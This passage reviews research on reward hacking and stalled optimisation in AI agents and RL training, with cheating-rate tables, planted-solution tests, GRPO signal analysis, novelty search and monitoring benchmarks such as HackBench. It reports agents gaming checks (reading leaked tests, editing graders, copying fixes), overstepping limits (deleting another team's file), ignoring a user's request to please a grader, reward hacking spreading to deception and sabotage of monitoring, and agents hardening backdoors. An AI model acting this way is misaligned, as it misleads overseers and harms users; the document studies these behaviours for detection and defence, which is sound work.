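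Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece of code that worked alone but not with the rest. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues also call this reward hacking, though they acknowledge it isn't deliberate. Some of the gap between visible and held-out scores reflects inability, which may be why weaker models had larger gaps in this study while other studies found more cheating among stronger models.

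Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Better tests seem to help when the agent could have done the job and had no reason to, but they can't give it an ability it lacks.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. For each model, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the scenarios as ordinary tasks in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.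 In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them, but outsiders also can't check how natural the scenarios are.

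Cheating also occurs outside tests designed to detect it. Rogero cites a Cursor audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out, so much of the score did not measure coding ability.

### Whether telling them not to helps

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested whether telling agents not to cheat stops them, using 89 coding and computer-administration tasks. They put the official solution and the tests in a directory the agent could reach, as if someone had leaked them. They also installed software to log any access, so they didn't have to rely on a human or an AI judge to spot the cheating. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, from no warning to a ban on reading that directory. The table shows the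 percentage of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
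| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the models, a general warning roughly halved how often they opened the files, and more specific warnings nearly eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with a general warning than without one, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the increase could be chance. Its rate fell sharply only when the instructions named the kind of file. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because designers who knew about a leak would fix it.

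The figures for runs without a warning need careful interpretation. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the directory instructs agents to keep out, but it only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Because it had read the tests, the result is useless as a measure of ability, but this is hardly deception. However, the logs record only the planted shortcuts, so agents may have used others.

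Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, as the simple training model would predict. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, which means many agents can't have spent long on an honest attempt beforehand.

Earlier models responded less to instructions. In METR's 2025 tests, which Rogero reproduces, one model hacked in 80% of attempts. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, it hacked in 95% of attempts.

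### Training that favours the grader

As well as reinforcing particular shortcuts, reinforcement learning may teach a model to seek whatever its grader rewards. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave the copies opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be the cause. The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to pursue known targets.

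Researchers tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. When what the grader rewarded conflicted with what users or developers wanted, the models tended to follow the grader. On some coding and alignment tasks, later versions did so more than earlier ones. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but the surrounding data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly disregarded the user's request.

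In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training on reward hacking strengthened this tendency. The released o3 also had safety training, so the results don't show how it behaves. But they suggest that a model may look for other shortcuts after one is removed.

Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which exploit rates rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning after the main training.

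### A faulty measure or a cheating model

Reward hacking can look like a fault of the measure. Wang and colleagues argue that any practical score reduces a complicated goal to a few numbers, so a valid proof and a convincing fake may receive the same mark. A strong optimiser will then produce whichever is easier. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Rogero gives the example of image classifiers trained to detect pneumonia, which learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

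The recitation study supports this view, because Codex stopped memorising answers once doing so no longer raised its score. Faulty measures are also common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, in which researchers told three frontier models to look for exploits. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, without seeing the code that checked their answers. Many tasks had several, so blocking one could leave others open. The audit did not measure how agents behave when they aren't told to look for exploits.

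But a faulty measure can't explain why models behave so differently on the same test. In the recitation study, Claude saw the same printed answers as Codex and copied none of them. Gray Swan's rates differ between models by a factor of nearly 80. The tendency can also spread beyond the original task. In an Anthropic experiment that Rogero describes, learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. It did much less of this when the training instructions explicitly allowed the hacks. The effect of the same faulty measure therefore depended on what the training had presented as acceptable.

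This tendency varies between benchmarks, however. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios is encouraging, but the model may still behave badly in a different research loop.

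A hack requires a loophole and a model that exploits it. Closing the loophole is the more dependable fix when developers can find it, because it works whatever the model's tendencies. If nobody has foreseen the loophole, developers have to rely on the model not to exploit it, and even a model that rarely cheats may do so during a long search. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of independent attempts, a search through 100 attempts would have about a 55% chance of including at least one cheat. If the cheat also had the highest score, the search would keep it, as AIDE kept the lookup table.

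## Scores that reach their ceiling or give no direction

An agent gains nothing by cheating on a test it already passes, but the test can't guide further improvement. A score can reach its ceiling while the real goal is still far off. It also gives no direction when every available candidate gets the same mark, and it can lead the agent away from the goal if getting there requires going through solutions that score worse.

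### When nearly every candidate passes

Suppose one program fails on 1% of inputs and another on 0.1%, and a test runs each on ten random inputs. There is about a 90% chance that both get full marks, although one fails ten times as often as the other. The test is *saturated*, meaning that nearly every candidate passes, so it can't rank them.

Saturation has a cost that one can calculate in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model answers each problem G times, and each answer gets a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. GRPO compares each mark with the average for the group, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If all G marks are the same, every answer is exactly average and the group gives no learning signal. For a model that gets the problem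 right with probability p each time, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 | No signal, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | almost never |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the model solves 5% of the time is as likely to give no signal as one it solves 95% of the time.

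Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. They proved that when k of the G answers are right, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the marks, √(k(G − k))/G. With eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 when seven are right. A single failure among eight answers therefore still gives a fairly strong signal, and the problem near the ceiling is mostly that failures become rare.

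Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that a Llama model had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would give no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many attempts per problem. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 attempts and 4.0% on none. In a simulated training run, the share of problems giving no signal rose as the model improved, because it solved more problems on every attempt.

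Groups of answers that all receive the same score can also hinder training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems that a model had answered either always correctly or always wrongly in 512 attempts. The rewards gave no signal, so the KL penalty dominated the updates and training mainly kept the model close to where it started.

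### Getting a signal back

The simplest remedy is to remove problems that are too easy or too hard before training starts. But *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such a filter soon lags behind the model's improving ability. A method called DAPO instead generates the answers first, discards any group of answers that all received the same score, and continues until the batch is full. This keeps up with the model but wastes the computation used to generate the discarded answers.

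In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) tried to predict which problems would give mixed results. The method sorts problems into nine bins by how often the untrained model solved them in eight attempts. It keeps an estimate of how mixed each bin's results currently are, and mostly picks from the bins with the highest estimates. The estimates become more uncertain for bins it hasn't used for a while, so it eventually tries those bins again. The table compares the approaches on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with eight problems per training step and eight answers to each.

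| Choice of problems | Accuracy on held-out problems | Silent groups used in training | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5% | – | – |
| Random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Filtered once, before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Predicted during training | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

This setting was one of the two most favourable to the prediction method. Koyluoglu tested ten ways of dividing the batch. Prediction beat random choice by only 0.64 points on average and did worse in three of the ten.

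The gain also did not depend on how many silent groups the method removed. In one setting it removed 55% of them and lost 1.4 points, and in another it removed 57% and gained 2.1. The variety of difficulty within each training step predicted the gain best, but when Koyluoglu increased that variety directly, accuracy improved much less than expected from the correlation. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO-style filtering averaged 70.6, slightly below the 71.2 it reached with plain GRPO.

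Silent groups waste computing power, but removing them helps only if the problems that replace them are useful. *ReNCE* (2026) reports significantly better results from keeping only problems on which at least half the answers were wrong than from just dropping the silent groups. Another option is to keep the problems and make the answers within each group more varied, which reduced the number of silent groups in *QuasiMoTTo* (2026).

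When a model's problems have become too easy for it, developers can supply harder ones. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes a way to evolve new problems that are challenging but still solvable. Koyluoglu cites a system called R-Zero, in which one model writes problems for another to solve. The writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the solver's most common answer.

Finer scoring can also help, because it can give two wrong answers different amounts of partial credit. But partial credit is a new proxy and can create new shortcuts, as the targets did in OpenAI's boat race. It also still matters which problems are chosen. On a research task with graded marks, Koyluoglu's method for choosing problems reached the same final score as random choice with 45% as many answers.

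Most of these remedies need the model to succeed occasionally, because right-or-wrong marks give GRPO no direction on a problem the model never solves. In Koyluoglu's experiments, training on better-chosen problems mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. It solved 15.1% of problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2% after training on random problems. Under both methods, the model solved about 36 of the 500 test problems that it had never solved before training, but two runs with the same settings differed by about 32 such problems, so most of these new solutions were probably luck.

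### When the route to the goal scores worse

A score can also point in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such an objective *deceptive* and give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. A score based on the distance between the fingers would correctly register the escape, but it would fall during the push needed to get there.

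Hill-climbing works poorly when the score doesn't reflect partial progress. Suppose getting past a stall requires three particular changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any attempt, and the score improves only after all three. A search that kept each change as it appeared, in any order, would need about 180 attempts on average. A search that keeps only improvements would have to make all three changes in the same attempt, which would take about a million attempts on average.

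Lehman and Stanley tested an alternative called *novelty search*, which ignores the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. They used it to evolve small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In the ordinary search, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, so a robot that finished in a dead end near the goal scored well.

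In the novelty version, a robot's score was the average distance between its final position and the k most similar final positions on record:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, i-th nearest neighbour).

The record included the current population and an archive of robots that were unusual when they appeared. The program still checked whether each robot had reached the goal so that it could stop, but the check didn't affect which robots reproduced. As a control, a third version assigned scores at random.

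| Maze | Scored by closeness to goal | Scored by novelty | Scored at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, the search that rewarded closeness to the goal took about three times as many trials as novelty search, averaging 56,334 against 18,274. On the hard maze, it did no better than chance. Robots there had to move well away from the goal before they could reach it, and the objective penalised them for doing so.

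Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres when the score was the distance walked. Scoring by distance favoured robots that lunged forward and fell, whereas novelty search also kept robots that fell in new ways, some of which led to a steady gait.

### Objections to novelty search

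With the maze's outer walls removed, novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs. Robots could now leave the maze and reach new places by wandering off in slightly different directions, without learning anything about mazes. The ordinary search did no better, so the result shows a limit of novelty search but isn't evidence for using the objective instead. On a task with a much larger space of solutions, Cuccu and Gomez found that novelty search had no advantage over ordinary selection, although novelty could still help by keeping the population varied.

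Someone also has to decide what counts as different behaviour. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) points out that this takes prior knowledge of which features matter, though not of how they matter. In the maze, the final position was an obvious choice. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places counted as the same. Novelty search was less sensitive to precision. With a grid that recognised only 16 final positions, it still solved the maze but took about three times as many trials.

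A theoretical paper, *Novelty search*, argues that in the long run the method behaves like a uniform random search over behaviours. This is useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly. Picking neural networks at random mostly produces robots that do much the same thing, which is why random scores did so badly on the hard maze.

Solving the maze may not require a search for novelty. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) describes dividing a maze into areas and treating the reward earned in each as a separate objective. Selection on these separate scores worked better as their number increased, and with 16 or 64 scores it beat an established method for keeping solutions diverse. The single score had hidden useful differences between robots. However, someone still had to choose a helpful way to divide the maze.

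Lehman and Stanley don't claim that novelty search is better in general. Because it doesn't reward refining a solution it has already found, they suggest passing its best results to an ordinary optimiser. They cite another researcher's replication, in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but combining novelty with the objective gave more exact solutions.

### Keeping different solutions alive

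*Quality-diversity* methods combine the two aims by looking for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. The best-known, MAP-Elites, works like this:

1. It divides the possible solutions into a grid by features such as length or style.
2. It picks a solution from the grid and changes it.
3. It scores the new solution and works out which cell it belongs in.
4. It keeps the new solution if that cell is empty or if the solution there has a lower score.

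A short program that scores 0.7 can therefore survive alongside a long one that scores 0.9, and the short one may turn out to be the better starting point.

Several systems that use language models to evolve code have adopted this idea. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a program database inspired by MAP-Elites and by *island* models, in which separate populations evolve side by side. AlphaEvolve's developers gave few details, but an open-source version, OpenEvolve, sorts programs by features such as complexity and difference from other programs. According to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), it also shows the language model a few programs from elsewhere in the grid, along with the one it is meant to improve. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms in a similar way, argues for the grid because always changing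 the best program would quickly stall the search.

The evidence that the grid helps is mixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results, because simply keeping the highest-scoring programs wasn't enough. But in the controlled comparison in Smith's DNA project, the best program from every version of the loop, evolutionary or not, scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on the full benchmark.

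The two results are compatible. CodeEvolve worked on mathematical problems such as packing shapes into a small space, where the score is the goal itself, so a better search is enough. Smith's proxy was only a rough guide to the full benchmark. MAP-Elites still uses the proxy to decide which program to keep in each cell, so a grid can help a stuck search move on but can't correct a faulty measure.

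### An agent run that outgrew its metric

GRPO learns only from scores, but a research agent also has a description of the task, so it can keep working after its score has reached the ceiling. This happened in one of the runs by Arcadia Impact's alignment team. The task was to give a model a *backdoor* (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) that would survive further training and not harm the model's general abilities. The evaluation put each submission through one fixed round of further training, then tested the backdoor and the general abilities.

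The metric saturated immediately. The agents then, independently of one another, built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to make backdoors survive random further training. The team judged this by far its most successful run and was surprised enough to repeat it with one fewer agent. The agents again noticed the saturation, built stronger tests and tried equivalent strategies.

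The team thinks that because the agents could no longer raise their scores, they were free to pursue the task's intended goal. With everyone at the ceiling, resubmitting in the hope of a luckier score can't improve anyone's position. This explanation fits the blog-post run, where a noisy score could always go a little higher and the agents did little besides chase it.

However, the agents replaced an easy metric with harder ones and kept optimising, so the run may equally show the value of a better metric. The task also made harder metrics unusually easy to find. Researchers can test more rigorously whether a backdoor survives by applying more or different training, but there is no such obvious way to judge a blog post more rigorously. The blog-post task's one-sided brief may also have encouraged bad behaviour itself.

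The run's success is also less certain than it would be with a fixed outside test, because the agents chose their own harder tests and may have chosen ones that suited their methods. Their descriptions of their work became so hard to follow that the team struggled to check it. The repeat makes it unlikely that the agents' response was a fluke, but it used the same task and the same saturated metric, so it can't show whether the task or the metric caused the response. Repeating the backdoor task with a metric that still had room to rise would test the team's explanation more directly.

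## Detecting a stall and getting past it

In the backdoor run, Arcadia Impact's agents noticed on their own that their metric had reached its ceiling. More often the agents carry on, and someone outside the loop has to check whether the gains are real. The kind of stall matters because a stronger search helps on a search plateau but does more harm after a turning point.

### A diagnostic procedure

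Five checks, most of which the 2026 studies used in some form, separate the main possibilities:

1. Run the unchanged starting solution about ten times and calculate the standard deviation of its scores. Ten runs give this figure to within roughly a quarter.
2. Pick candidates from the whole climb, including the start, several from the middle and the top few. Score each of them again on the proxy, so that a lucky first score no longer counts.
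3. Score the same candidates on a held-out evaluation, with repeats.
4. Compare the gains on the two measures from one candidate to the next.
5. Read the logs of the top candidates for anything that raised the score without doing the task.

| Proxy, scored again | Held-out evaluation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears | No gain | Noise |
| No longer rising | No longer rising | Search plateau, or a score at its ceiling |
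| Still rising | Rising | No stall yet |
| Still rising | Level | Stall |
| Still rising | Falling | Past the turning point |

Reward hacking can produce either of the last two rows, so the scores alone can't identify it.

Comparing candidates from different stages of the run shows whether the later optimisation achieved anything. The comparison should use gains in score rather than absolute scores, since a held-out test may simply be harder. In Amazon's puzzle campaign, each point gained in development score brought 0.8 points on the leaderboard over the first two rounds, but only about 0.1 in the third.

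Flat held-out scores are weak evidence of a stall if the test is noisy. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1 point. The difference between two candidates then has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a real gain of 1 point will usually be indistinguishable from noise. With 16 repeats of each candidate, the comparison would detect that gain about 80% of the time. Without the repeats, flat scores show only that any gain is small.

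### Search plateaus and how loops left them

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon engineers hit a plateau in an automated search for improvements to a system that recommends books. They spent twelve weeks using AutoResearch, a method from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits a training script, runs it and keeps the edits that raise a score. The score was Recall@6, which measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books the system ranks as most similar to an earlier purchase. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

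| Who did the search | Best Recall@6 | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, over four engineer-weeks (the baseline) | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent, changing only settings and model architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent, rewriting the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| The same, plus an agent that fixed bugs before each run | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| The same, plus a critic | 6.90% | 1.82 |

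The critic was another language model. Only if the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments did it write a few sentences suggesting a different part of the design space. In its most useful message, it told the researcher agent that the problem lay in how the system represented its input, not in the model, and to add information about which books people buy together. Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments and later reached 6.90%.

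The engineers chose the critic's settings by trial. The critic reacted to noise when its window was three experiments, and a window of eight delayed its reaction until the loop had wasted days of computing. The 8% threshold is also sensible, because at a score of 5.48% it equals 0.44 percentage points, which is more than the standard deviation of 0.28 in the final model's score across evaluation dates.

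The same variation inflates the headline result of 6.90%, which comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline, so almost a quarter of the gain came from reporting the best date instead of the average. The evidence about the critic is also weaker than it looks in the table, because the team added each agent to a campaign already under way. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that extra experiments, rather than the new agents, may explain some of the progress. Recall@6 is itself a proxy, and the company had started online pilots but had not yet confirmed that customers benefited.

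A pair of flat lines can also result from a fault in the loop itself. In a second Amazon system, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluator ran out of time, until a person intervened. The agent also tried training for 100 epochs (passes over the data) at least six times, although its instructions said that this had failed and that it should not try again. Anyone diagnosing a plateau should first check that the loop is running new experiments and that they finish.

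*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a response to plateaus under more controlled conditions. It gave six research agents the same language model, code editor and budget of 100 steps on 18 machine-learning tasks. Karpathy's hill-climber, the simplest of the six, improved held-out results by an average of 0.192, on a scale where 0 is the starting code's score and 1 is the full range of the measure. The best of the others, an elaborate tree search, achieved 0.193.

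The two had different strengths. Hill-climbing did best on tasks where small edits often help and poorly on tasks where they rarely do, because it discards any edit that doesn't immediately raise the score. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts by hill-climbing. If its score hasn't risen for a set number of steps, it goes back to several of its best solutions so far and develops each one as a separate branch. This agent averaged 0.208.

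That lead is small. The tree search's three runs differed so much on one of the 18 tasks that this task alone adds an uncertainty of about 0.01 to that method's overall average. The pattern across tasks is better evidence, since the new agent ranked first or second both where small edits often helped and where they rarely did. But Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks into these groups after seeing the results.

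An agent can broaden its search without trying more kinds of solution. Across all 324 runs by the original six agents, the number of distinct kinds of solution had no relationship with the final result, but agents did slightly better if they moved far from the starting code in a few consistent directions.

The clearest example of optimisation restarting after a stall comes from an experiment at Meta. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write benchmarks for other research agents that were meant to be hard but fair. One benchmark asked agents to repair code with hidden faults that harm training. The model Muse Spark still scored above 92 out of 100 on this benchmark after five rounds of revision.

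The researchers then split the run in two. One copy continued alone, and a person gave the other copy three instructions: set tasks that take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the code behaves.

| Model attempting the benchmark | Score without guidance | Score with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron (held out) | 83.8 | 48.8 |

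Lower scores mean a harder benchmark. The agent never saw Nemotron's results, so the difference there shows that it had found more than weaknesses peculiar to the other two models. Because the two copies shared their first five rounds, this comparison is fairer than Amazon's, but it is still only one run. The instructions were also specific. When a person in the same study gave only a one-sentence goal at the start, one benchmark became barely harder than the one the agent had produced without guidance.

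### When the scores can't separate the candidates

Near a strong baseline, the differences between candidates may be smaller than the noise in their scores. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate is then close to choosing at random, unless other evidence separates them.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) gives an example from climate science. An agent tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, so predicting less fire was an easy way to raise the overall score. But this could ruin the predictions for places that do burn, such as boreal forest.

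| Candidate | Overall score | Change in the boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The two candidates' overall scores differ by 0.0007, and both are within 0.006 of the baseline, so this measure gives no reason to prefer either candidate or to claim an improvement. Their boreal scores differ by more than a hundred times as much. The damage in the boreal region doesn't show in the average because improvements in other regions cancelled it out.

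In this study, a program outside the agent decided whether to reject a candidate or restart an agent that had stopped. After an evaluation finished, the program sent the evidence to a second language model, which judged where each candidate helped and where it did harm. In this run, the program rejected the higher-scoring candidate and kept the one that did less harm. In another run, it kept the agent from finishing and made it try more combinations, but the run still kept the baseline, so more searching doesn't guarantee an improvement.

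Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that a prompt can't do this job, because the agent that reads it is also trying to raise the score and can't act on it after stopping. Their comparison gives this some support, since an agent with a demanding prompt that already required regional checks found a real improvement but still worsened results in the boreal regions. However, the clearest evidence comes from a single run, and the judge used the same language model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so it probably had similar blind spots. The more certain lesson is that a held-out evaluation should report results for each important group separately, because even an accurate average can hide a collapse in one of them.

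### Telling hacking from an ordinary stall

A sudden jump on one measure alone is a warning sign. A coding model from the company Poolside suddenly rose to the top of a leaderboard, above much larger models. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the model's scores on other benchmarks did not jump. The test environments contained the projects' full change history, and the model had looked up the solutions there.

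The most direct test is to close the suspected loophole and score the same system again. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus's scores on coding benchmarks dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the change history and restricted internet access. The size of such a drop shows how much of the score depended on the loophole, provided the restrictions don't also remove something the task legitimately needs.

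Researchers can also plant a loophole and check whether an agent exploits it. The tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026) contain a shortcut that works on the public data but not on the held-out data, so relying on it produces a gap between the agent's two scores. Roth and colleagues instead log access to planted files, which identifies the act directly. Both methods detect only the shortcuts that researchers planted.

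For those, someone has to read the logs, which are too long for people to read in full. Meta's HackBench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether language models can do this. It contains 169 logs of agents working on machine-learning research, each with at least one hack. The median log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The model has to identify the exact commands that form the hack.

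In 41 of the logs, the agents had hacked on their own. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert a hack into a log and changed the later output to match, because agents rarely hacked when told not to and produced only a few kinds of hack when they did. The inserted hacks included editing the grader to keep the best result instead of the average, and training on test data.

| Monitor | Flagged commands that were hacks | Hacking commands found | F1 |
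|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, calculated for each log and then averaged. If a log contains one hacking command and a monitor flags that command plus one innocent one, its F1 for that log is 67. The monitor with the best score, 64.88, would therefore often lead a human reviewer to the right place, but on average it missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in a log.

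HackBench has no honest logs, so it can't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. In a loop where few runs involve hacking, false alarms could take up most of a reviewer's time. The benchmark may also be easier or harder than real monitoring, since three-quarters of its logs contain hacks that a language model was asked to write.

Detection works better on shorter tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat, found that language models were highly effective at spotting clear-cut hacks and that held-out tests added very little. The hacks included writing expected answers into the code and editing the test files, which are easy to recognise in a short program. Held-out tests are still useful in a research loop, because they can reveal that something is wrong when the log is too long to check reliably, and they also catch stalls in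 which nobody cheated. Arcadia Impact's check-ins are another low-effort way to decide which logs to read first.

### Remedies that push less hard

Once the problem is clear, some remedies limit the damage from a bad proxy and others make further progress possible.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier | Avoids harm | Gives up any later gains |
| Penalise distance from the start | Avoids harm | Also holds back good changes |
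| Quantilise | Limits harm | Gives up the highest scores |
| Combine reward models cautiously | Mostly avoids harm | More computing; rejects some unusual good answers |
| Limit feedback from the test set | Keeps the test trustworthy | Less information to steer by |
| Retrain the proxy | Restores progress | New labels each time |
| Change the measure | Restores progress | Expert judgement |

Stopping earlier is the simplest remedy. In training, this takes little extra work if the developers have saved earlier versions of the model, because they can test several and keep the best. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the number of samples at which the true reward peaks. It requires some candidates with both a proxy score and a true score.

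A rough version takes one formula. Rank M such candidates from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let r_i be the true score of the candidate in place i. The expected true score of the best of n is then approximately

Σ r_i × [(i/M)^n − ((i − 1)/M)^n].

One set of labelled candidates therefore gives an estimate for every value of n, without a separate search for each. The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches M. With 500 labelled candidates, the top one accounts for about 10% of the estimate at n = 50 and 63% at n = 500.

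If no true scores are available, developers can use the early-stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues, though it can stop too soon.

A penalty on distance from the starting policy works in a similar way. In the gold-model experiments it had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, and heavy-tailed rewards can defeat it altogether. Khalaf and colleagues describe two ways to get a comparable effect without training. *Best-of-Poisson* draws the number of samples at random, and its results come very close to those of the best possible policy under a KL penalty. *Soft best-of-n* draws a fixed number of candidates, then picks candidate i with probability

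exp(λ × score_i) / Σ exp(λ × score_j).

If three candidates score 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, then λ = 10 gives them probabilities of about 73%, 27% and almost zero of being selected. With λ = 1, the probabilities are about 49%, 44% and 7%. The candidate with the highest score, which may rank first because of an error, is no longer selected every time.

The benefit of soft best-of-n seems to be modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Without selection, 43.8% of attempts completed the task safely. With 75 candidates, moderate settings raised this by 8 to 9 points, and a very soft setting lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, so users would still need true scores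 to choose one.

### Quantilisation

A *quantiliser* picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the candidates that some trusted process would produce, such as the actions of a human expert, instead of always taking the candidate with the highest score. *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2015) introduces the idea, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI.

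Quantilisation is appealing because it limits expected harm whatever is wrong with the proxy. Sampling from the top tenth of a trusted process's actions, as ranked by the proxy, makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under that process, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. In general, sampling from the top fraction q raises expected harm by a factor of at most 1/q.

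Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is disastrous but gets the highest score. A search that takes the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates will choose a disastrous one about 63% of the time. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% will do so 1% of the time.

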